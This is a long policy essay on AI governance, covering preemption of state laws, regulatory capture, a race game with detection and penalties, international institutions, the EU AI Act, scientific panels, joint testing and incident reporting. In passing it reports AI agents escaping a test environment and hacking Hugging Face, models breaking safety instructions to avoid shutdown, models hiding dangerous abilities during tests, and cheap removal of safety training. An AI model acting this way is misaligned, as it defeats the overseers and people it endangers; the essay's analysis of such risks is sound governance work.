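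Companies that operate in many places want one set of rules. American state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA estimates that a national law overriding the states' AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from assumed faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of what companies spend complying with different laws.

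CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. At a debate Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the privacy advocate Alan Butler replied that Congress could find the strongest state protections and make them national. His answer would work between countries too. Common rules can be strict or lax, so a government should ask whether they set a minimum or replace stricter existing rules.

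Finally, rules can protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei wants measures against the unauthorised distillation of frontier models. These could improve security, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but they would also close one of the cheapest ways for a small competitor to catch up.

### The charge of regulatory capture

President Trump responded to the September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often do seek regulation, and that they usually get rules that benefit them. A licence requirement, for example, can keep competitors out of a trade more reliably than low prices can.

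David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, he objected that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a company with $40 million in revenue would pay half. The large company may welcome the rule if it drives the small one out of business. If each company paid 0.1 per cent of its revenue instead, the small one would owe $40,000.

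The companies mainly reply that their proposed rules would apply only to the most powerful models. OpenAI exempted smaller projects in 2023, and Amodei's June plan has a compute threshold. This answers much of Sacks's objection, because a business that adapts a small model for its own use would fall well below the threshold. The fixed-cost argument is also weaker for a start-up that builds a frontier model. Such a company relies on investors' money, and if it spends $400 million on a model, the hypothetical $20 million would add 5 per cent to that expense.

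The exemption may shrink, however. Anthropic wants to review the threshold every year and eventually base it on capability, because developers will need less and less compute to build a dangerous model. That makes sense for safety, but it would bring cheaper models and poorer companies under the rules, and the fixed costs would matter much more to those companies. A legislature that lowers the threshold should therefore also reduce small developers' compliance costs, for instance by paying for their tests.

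Rules can favour the leading company even if compliance is free. Making every developer wait 90 days between models keeps the leader in front, whereas a ceiling on capability lets the others catch up. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in September and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore had something to gain from a waiting period. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further and compares the whole plan to a cartel. The comparison fits best where Amodei wants an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. It fits a public law less well, because legislators can set the limits themselves and change them over the companies' objections.

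Many critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects even a pause. A company may well prefer moderate regulation to a ban, and the choice is now more pressing because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that they may push an AI bill through. If a law is coming anyway, the companies it would probably regulate have good reason to propose a draft.

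### Four tests of a company's proposal

Nobody can read an executive's mind, and a self-interested proposal may still be a good one. A government can learn more by checking four things:

- whether the rules would bind the company that proposes them;
- whether they spare small firms that pose little risk;
- whether the company lobbies for the same thing when a real bill is under discussion;
- whether outsiders could enforce the rules against the company's wishes.

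Amodei's November plan is detailed enough to examine in this way.

The plan would clearly bind Anthropic, which has already begun to follow parts of it. Besides delaying its next model, the company has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security. It has also introduced a trial waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new model for research on the next one. But Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic can end its own waiting period whenever it likes. The evaluators' access has also been disappointing. According to thezvi, AI companies have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property.

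Small firms would mostly avoid the heaviest duties as long as the thresholds stay high, because the waiting period and the power to block training apply to models far beyond what most start-ups build.

Anthropic's lobbying largely matches its proposals. It supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected by 99 votes to 1. He now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, even though Anthropic would benefit from a single set of rules. His record is not entirely consistent, since he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. He says the risks were then too unclear for detailed legislation.

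The plan's outside enforcement is harder to judge. It looks strong on paper because a public authority could stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, but the authority would rely on risk reports written by companies and on evaluators who may depend on those companies. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic already maintains one safety framework to comply with California law and another for its own use.

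The American Conservative alleges that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. It reports that METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These reports don't show that an evaluator has softened a finding, but a firm with a contract that large has a strong reason to please its client. Anthropic itself said in its June proposal that evaluators must have no financial ties to the developer. Legislators could remove much of the problem by charging developers a fee and letting a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

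## Deciding which problems need an international answer

Governments and companies have proposed treaties, testing networks and inspectors, often without saying which problem each would solve. An institution that works for one problem can be useless for another. For example, inspectors do little to help two countries whose only problem is that their safety tests are incompatible, and a shared vocabulary won't stop two rivals from cheating when both gain by it.

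### A procedure in three steps

A designer can avoid much of this confusion by working in a fixed order.

1. Name the problem. Specify who causes the harm, who suffers it, and why those responsible don't already stop. "AI risk" is too broad to pass this step.
2. Ask whether one state or one company could solve the problem alone, with its own laws, market or equipment.
3. If none could, choose an international function, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance. Only then decide which institution should carry it out.

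The second step removes more candidates than one might expect. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from users. The makers may be anywhere, but their apps reach Europeans mostly through a few companies that the EU can fine, so the EU can largely enforce the ban alone. It cannot control the use of a stolen frontier model this way, because a thief abroad can use the model to attack a European hospital without selling anything in Europe.

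Quantum computing also creates some problems that can be solved alone and others that require cooperation. A bank can protect the records on its own servers by replacing their encryption, but to protect its payments, it needs the banks at the other end to change their encryption too.

### Why rivals race

A race is the hardest problem to solve alone, as a simple game shows. Two developers, or the two states that host them, each choose either to be cautious and test fully before every advance, or to go fast. The numbers are the value of each outcome to each player.

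| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being cautious and 2 by going fast. Each player therefore gains 1 by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious doesn't solve it, because each player still gains 1 by breaking the promise.

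Now suppose that an outside body detects a fast player with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *P*. Going fast then costs *d* × *P* on average. Against a cautious rival, speed is worth 4 − *d* × *P* and caution 3. Against a fast rival, speed is worth 2 − *d* × *P* and caution 1. In both cases caution is the better choice when

*d* × *P* > 1.

With a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent for caution to be the better choice. At 30 per cent, the average penalty is 1.2, so speed is worth 2.8 against a cautious rival and 0.8 against a fast one, and caution is worth more in both cases. With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent. A penalty of 1 or less never makes caution the better choice, even if detection is certain.

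In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that where states have incentives to undercut each other's rules, an international institution may have to monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. Like Belfield, they suggest that a country outside the regime could lose access to computing power. Other states could also refuse to import its AI, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the UN's civil aviation agency. In the game, losing a benefit worth 4 deters a state as much as a fine of 4 does.

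Deterrence is harder when inspectors sometimes penalise cautious players by mistake. If they do so with probability *f*, a cautious player also faces an average penalty of *f* × *P*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *P* > 1. With a penalty of 4 and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the probability of detection must exceed 35 per cent. In AI, inspectors are more likely to make mistakes when they judge a developer's safety tests than when they count its chips.

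The 25 per cent threshold also assumes that going fast gains only 1 over caution. If going fast alone were worth 10, the gain against a cautious rival would be 7, and a penalty of 4 would not deter it even with certain detection. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI may see the race that way. Negotiators therefore have to estimate what each party thinks it could win before they argue about inspections.

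### What the two-player game omits

In the real race, five companies lead at the frontier and others follow within months. A developer outside an agreement can win the prize that the members give up, so the penalty has to apply to every developer that could plausibly catch up, which is harder than watching one known rival.

Competitors are also unequal. A developer with a two-year lead has time to test its system and stay ahead, unlike one with a month's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2022) model technology races and find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also find that investing in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner. Funding safety research therefore cannot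 replace an agreement on restraint.

Governments may disagree about the danger, and their views can change the game. A government that considers the danger small may value an open race at 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from joint caution, and then it has no reason to sign an agreement. If both governments believe that a reckless winner would probably suffer in the disaster too, going fast alone might be worth 2 to them instead of 4. Each would then do better to be cautious if the other is cautious, because 3 is more than 2, but would still do better to go fast if the other does. In that case, each mainly needs assurance that the other is being cautious. Penalties matter less, and an agreement that lets each government see what the other is doing may be enough.

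Nuclear history offers some support for this. As Hatz recounts, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast two attempts to control nuclear technology. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI before they share an understanding of what stability would mean.

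The game fits quantum computing less well. The main benefit of winning a race to build a code-breaking machine is access to other people's secrets. A state can reduce that benefit for a rival by replacing its own encryption, and it doesn't need the rival's consent to do so. It has no equally simple defence against a rival's most capable AI.

### Problems with other structures

Many cross-border problems are not races. They differ in what keeps the parties from solving them, and this determines whether an agreement needs enforcement.

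In some cases **everyone's safety depends most on the weakest member**. Suppose 20 countries each hold a copy of a dangerous model's weights, and each has a 95 per cent chance of preventing theft for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If one country's chance is only 50 per cent, the chance that all succeed falls to 19 per cent. Improving one strong country's security from 95 to 99 per cent would then add less than one percentage point, while bringing the weak country up to 95 per cent would nearly double the overall chance. Helping the weak country therefore makes every country safer, including those that pay for the help.

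Whether such a problem needs enforcement depends on why the member is weak. A government that lacks trained staff needs money and advice, and a penalty would leave it with less of both, whereas one that attracts companies with lax rules will not change until it loses something. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, deals with both kinds of country. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

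**Incompatible standards** require only coordination to fix. If two countries use different safety tests, for instance, a developer has to pass both. Once everyone uses the same method, whether for tests or for encryption, nobody gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs little enforcement. Choosing the method is harder, because each party would prefer its own. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) cites research by von Ingersleben that gives some grounds for optimism. American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, although their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. Enforcement becomes necessary only when a company can profit by falsely claiming to meet the standard.

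**Missing information** is also partly a coordination problem. A government that learns of a dangerous fault in a model usually loses little by warning others, and it benefits from their warnings. A company may have more to lose, since a report can damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. States can therefore exchange reports under a fairly light agreement, but each needs a domestic law that requires companies to report faults.

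**Unequal access** is a problem of resources. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which companies rent out computing power. Only 30 countries have cloud regions with graphics processing units, and the United States and China together have 49 such regions, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years, but cheaper use doesn't give a country the means to train a model in its own languages.

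Someone has to pay for the missing chips, and each donor would rather the others did. Punishing anyone will not produce them. A single company can help by publishing a model's weights, as several have done, but that can worsen another problem, because safety training can be easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The conditions on access may therefore need enforcement even though the transfer itself does not.

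### Whether national rules would be enough

A government might rely on its own law instead of international agreements. Maas and Villalobos describe this as the first of several approaches to governing AI. The government of a large market regulates its own companies and importers, and the effects spread abroad because foreign companies adapt their products. When the EU has this kind of influence, it is called the Brussels effect, and the EU AI Act is the best available test of how far this influence can reach.

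On paper, the EU AI Act applies well beyond the EU. Its *Article 2* covers any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

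Much of the EU AI Act already applies, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) give the current dates.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 |
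| Documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine those providers; duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
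| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has begun to use its powers, and it did not need a treaty to question American companies. Its AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

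The incidents also expose a gap in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that the Act applies to an agent loose on the internet. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act also exempts all military and national security uses, so it cannot restrain a race between armed forces.

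The Act's computing threshold also limits its reach. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Gomes points out that many models small enough to run on ordinary computers fall below that threshold, and that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power.

Enforcement capacity is also limited. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission announced a team of 38 people in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the advocacy group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the same group and its allies complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

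The race game suggests that the fines may be too small. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most €150 million, which is small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Exclusion from the EU market would hurt the company far more, but European customers would lose access to the product.

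Other governments can limit the EU's influence too. Anthropic proposed in late May to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but the agency could not start testing until around September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that White House restrictions on foreign access had complicated the negotiations. The agency still had no access to the newer version, Mythos 5.1.

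People also evade restrictions imposed by the country that makes the technology. Gomes describes a smuggling network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference goes further in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), arguing that individual countries struggle to constrain AI at all. It supports its case for a UN-centred system with a count of recorded AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. This is weak evidence, because more than 60 per cent of the incidents concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability, and national law can deal with many of those.

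A country or bloc with a large market can therefore protect its own consumers and question the companies that want to sell there. It cannot govern foreign armies, smugglers or models that companies keep out of its market. The EU seems to agree, since Uuk reports that it is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU also has a commercial reason to want a pact, because rules that bind everyone would not put European companies at a disadvantage. A country with a small market, such as Barbados, can do much less through its own laws.

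### Matching problems to functions

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

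How they match these functions to objectives fits the distinction between coordination and enforcement. Harmonising national regulation requires common standards and help implementing them, but not monitoring. Managing rivalry between states requires monitoring and control of inputs. For safe development, they recommend standards and help with implementation, and list monitoring only as a possibility.

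Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, according to what the institution would mainly do: build scientific consensus, set political norms, coordinate national policies, enforce rules, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute AI's benefits. Ho and colleagues combine standards and monitoring in one proposed organisation, whereas Maas and Villalobos treat coordination and enforcement as separate models. Separating them helps in negotiations, because states that refuse inspectors may still agree on a common test.

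Both works deal only with AI, but the same functions can be applied to quantum computing.

| Problem | In AI | In quantum computing | What a solution needs | Functions from Ho and colleagues | Models from Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain by going fast | Developers cut testing to keep a lead | States race to build a code-breaking machine | Enforcement for AI; for quantum computing, mainly new encryption in each state | Monitor compliance, control inputs | Enforcement |
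| The weakest member sets everyone's safety | Thieves steal a model from the least secure site | One partner's old encryption exposes shared messages | Help for members that lack capacity, enforcement against those that profit from lax rules | Set standards, support implementation, monitor compliance | Policy coordination, enforcement |
| Incompatible standards | Regulators do not accept each other's tests | Programs with different encryption cannot communicate | Coordination | Set standards, support implementation | Norm-setting, policy coordination |
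| Missing information | Governments learn of incidents late or disagree about the danger | Governments do not know how close a code-breaking machine is | Coordination between states, legal duties for companies | Build consensus, support safety research | Scientific consensus-building, emergency response |
| Unequal access | Few countries have enough chips | Few countries have the machines or the specialists | Money, with enforceable conditions on dangerous uses | Develop the technology, distribute access | Joint research, distribution of benefits |
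| Harm that one state can stop | Apps that make sexual images without consent | Old encryption on an organisation's own servers | National law or the organisation's own action | None | None |

The table narrows the choice of institution but does not settle it. Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that they did not always assess whether their models achieve their aims, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping of functions is the best one. A real proposal can also fall into several rows, as the Finland–Norway call does. Only the verification part of that call requires states to accept outside checks, so governments could begin the rest while they negotiate verification.

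A new function doesn't always require a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos note that states increasingly extend existing rules and institutions instead of founding new ones, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with none above the others. International bodies with experienced committees already set technical standards. No comparable body monitors frontier developers, and one that did would need inspection powers that states have so far been reluctant to grant.

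## Agreeing on the facts through scientific panels, shared testing and incident reports

Of the problems governments face, missing information needs the lightest agreement, because governments can accept a common set of facts and still decide for themselves how to respond. For AI, they need a shared account of what the technology can do, which scientific panels and joint tests can provide, and of what has gone wrong with it, which incident reports can provide. Both are difficult to compile because companies hold most of the facts.

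### How the climate panel works

Proposals for a scientific body on AI usually take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their starting point. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It assesses research that other scientists have published and does none of its own. Each major report goes through four stages.

1. Governments agree on an outline.
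2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses the authors and tries to balance expertise and regions.
3. The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second to experts and governments, and answer every comment in writing. The 234 authors of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments.
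4. Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line with the authors, and release it only when no delegation objects. They accept the long report behind it as a whole.

The last stage gives the summary political weight, because a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dispute the science when negotiations begin. It also lets governments edit the summary, which is the part politicians read. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments thought the figures would hurt them in the climate talks. The figures stayed in the full report, and the authors can refuse any change that contradicts that report, so governments can remove an inconvenient finding from the summary but cannot easily add a false one.

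The procedure is also slow. The bureau chose the 2021 report's authors early in 2018, about three and a half years before publication. That delay is manageable in climate science. In AI, however, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to one study that the UN's AI panel cites. At that pace, systems at the end of a three-year procedure would handle tasks 35 to 512 times as long as those they could handle at the start.

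### Two panels for AI

The UN chose a faster design in August 2025, when General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual UN dialogue on AI governance (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months later.

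No government approved the text. The members had full control over its content and needed only broad agreement, so none had to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that it had included only findings with a broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This caution protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but it may also keep out early evidence of a new danger, which scientists tend to dispute because it is early.

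The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned it, and it covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and also co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The writers published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between.

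| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate science for its member governments | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for all UN members | Assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | Hundreds of experts, mostly government nominees | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | More than 100 experts under one chair |
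| Government control | Approval of the summary line by line | None over the text | Comments through nominated advisers |
| Speed | A full set of reports every five to seven years | Every year, with shorter briefs | About every year, with shorter updates |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

Neither AI body has governments approve its findings line by line, the step that makes the IPCC's conclusions hard for governments to disown. Dropping that step was probably the right choice, since a sentence on loss of control could be out of date before Washington and Beijing agreed on its wording. But it also means that a government can ignore a finding it dislikes. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio leads the work on both.

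### What the UN panel found

The panel warns above all that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, the best models' scores rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. When scores approach 100 per cent, a test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

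Other weaknesses in the evidence are harder to fix. A model may have memorised published answers during training, or it may recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability. In laboratory experiments, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

The panel also measured how concentrated AI development is. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves.

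The evidence on employment conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel's members take this as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. A government that read only one of these studies would be misled, and preventing that is perhaps the most useful thing a panel can do.

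The members say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to act but may not get it until it is too late. The panel's own timetable is an example. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in the month the report appeared, too late to be included, and the next annual report is due in May 2027. The panel can publish briefs on urgent developments in the meantime, and these may matter more than the annual report.

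More fundamentally, the panel has no right to inspect companies. Its members note that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the tests themselves. IPCC authors rarely have this problem, because anyone with instruments can measure the atmosphere. An AI panel that relies on published research will miss whatever companies have found but not disclosed.

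### Testing together

Government institutes that test models can examine the evidence more directly. In November 2024 ten of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

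The network's new name drops the word "safety", and its work has moved towards the science of measurement. These changes make the network easier for the present American government to support. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), promises that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Members that defend national interests can still agree on how to run a test, but they will find it harder to agree that a particular American model is dangerous.

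In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented things that were not in a document it had been given. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise, institutes tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. They also compared the verdicts of automated graders with those of human speakers and found that the two did not always agree.

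Two competent institutes can report very different results for the same model if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a certain cyberattack on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. One that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the attack as completed if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Both figures are correct, the first for a user who asks once and the second for an attacker who can keep trying.

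Chance also makes test results harder to compare. If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, its score is 45 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. If another institute reported 35 per cent on a similar set of 40 tasks, the difference could be due to chance alone.

The network's first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, covers these matters. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing a benchmark, matching settings and scoring rules, keeping logs, and getting the best performance from a model. The UN's envoy hopes that a regulator in Nairobi will be able to rely on a test from Singapore. The guide brings that closer, but the regulator also needs to know exactly what the Singaporeans did. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their purpose and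 methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

Access limits joint testing more than method does. The three models in those exercises all had downloadable weights, so the institutes needed nothing from the companies. The most capable models are usually closed, and their developers decide which governments can test them. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the American and British institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements. Membership in the network doesn't give Kenya's institute the same access, and even the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. Joint tests of older open models are good practice for the testers but tell them little about the latest closed models.

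A second system of shared tests is emerging. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading the effort to turn the standard into a global testing system. If that system and the network's guidance diverge, governments could have two sets of results for the same model and trust only those from their own side.

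### What counts as an incident

Tests show what a model might do, while incident reports record what it has done and can reveal faults that no tester thought to look for. The reports are useful only if everyone counts the same things. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls an event an incident if an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, rights, property or critical infrastructure, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which also means harm that has happened. An agent's failed attempt to break out of a test environment is a hazard at most, although a safety engineer would want to hear about it just as much as about an incident.

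California's law on frontier AI covers some of these near misses. For example, developers must report when a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
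|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI (from December 2027) | The provider | The authority of the country where the incident happened | Whatever the authorities publish |
| EU rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | The provider | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Whatever the authorities publish |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer | The state's emergency services office | An annual summary without names |
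| OECD incident database | Nobody; it draws on news coverage | Anyone | Everything in it |
| US–China channel | Each government | The other government | Nothing so far |

The public databases are the most widely read source, but their evidence is the weakest. A count based on news stories rises when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the technology gets no worse, and it misses every incident that a company keeps quiet. Reports to a regulator are better evidence but mostly stay within one jurisdiction. For example, no rule obliges the Commission to share OpenAI's reports with Singapore.

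Openness can also discourage reporting, because a company that expects press coverage of its mistakes will define "incident" as narrowly as it legally can. American aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A similar arrangement could work for AI near misses, but it should not cover incidents that hurt people, because the victims need to know whom to sue.

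### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement on incidents so far, and also the vaguest, came when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The US and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

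The channel is meant for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but across a border. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide whether the United States was attacking. A quick message explaining the accident and how to recognise and block the agents could prevent retaliation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche's warning that it is unclear how either government would convince the other in such a case.

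A government that really had attacked would also say it was an accident, so the message would need technical evidence, such as logs of what the agents did, and the company would have to hand it over quickly. A channel between governments therefore works only as fast as the companies on each side report to their own government.

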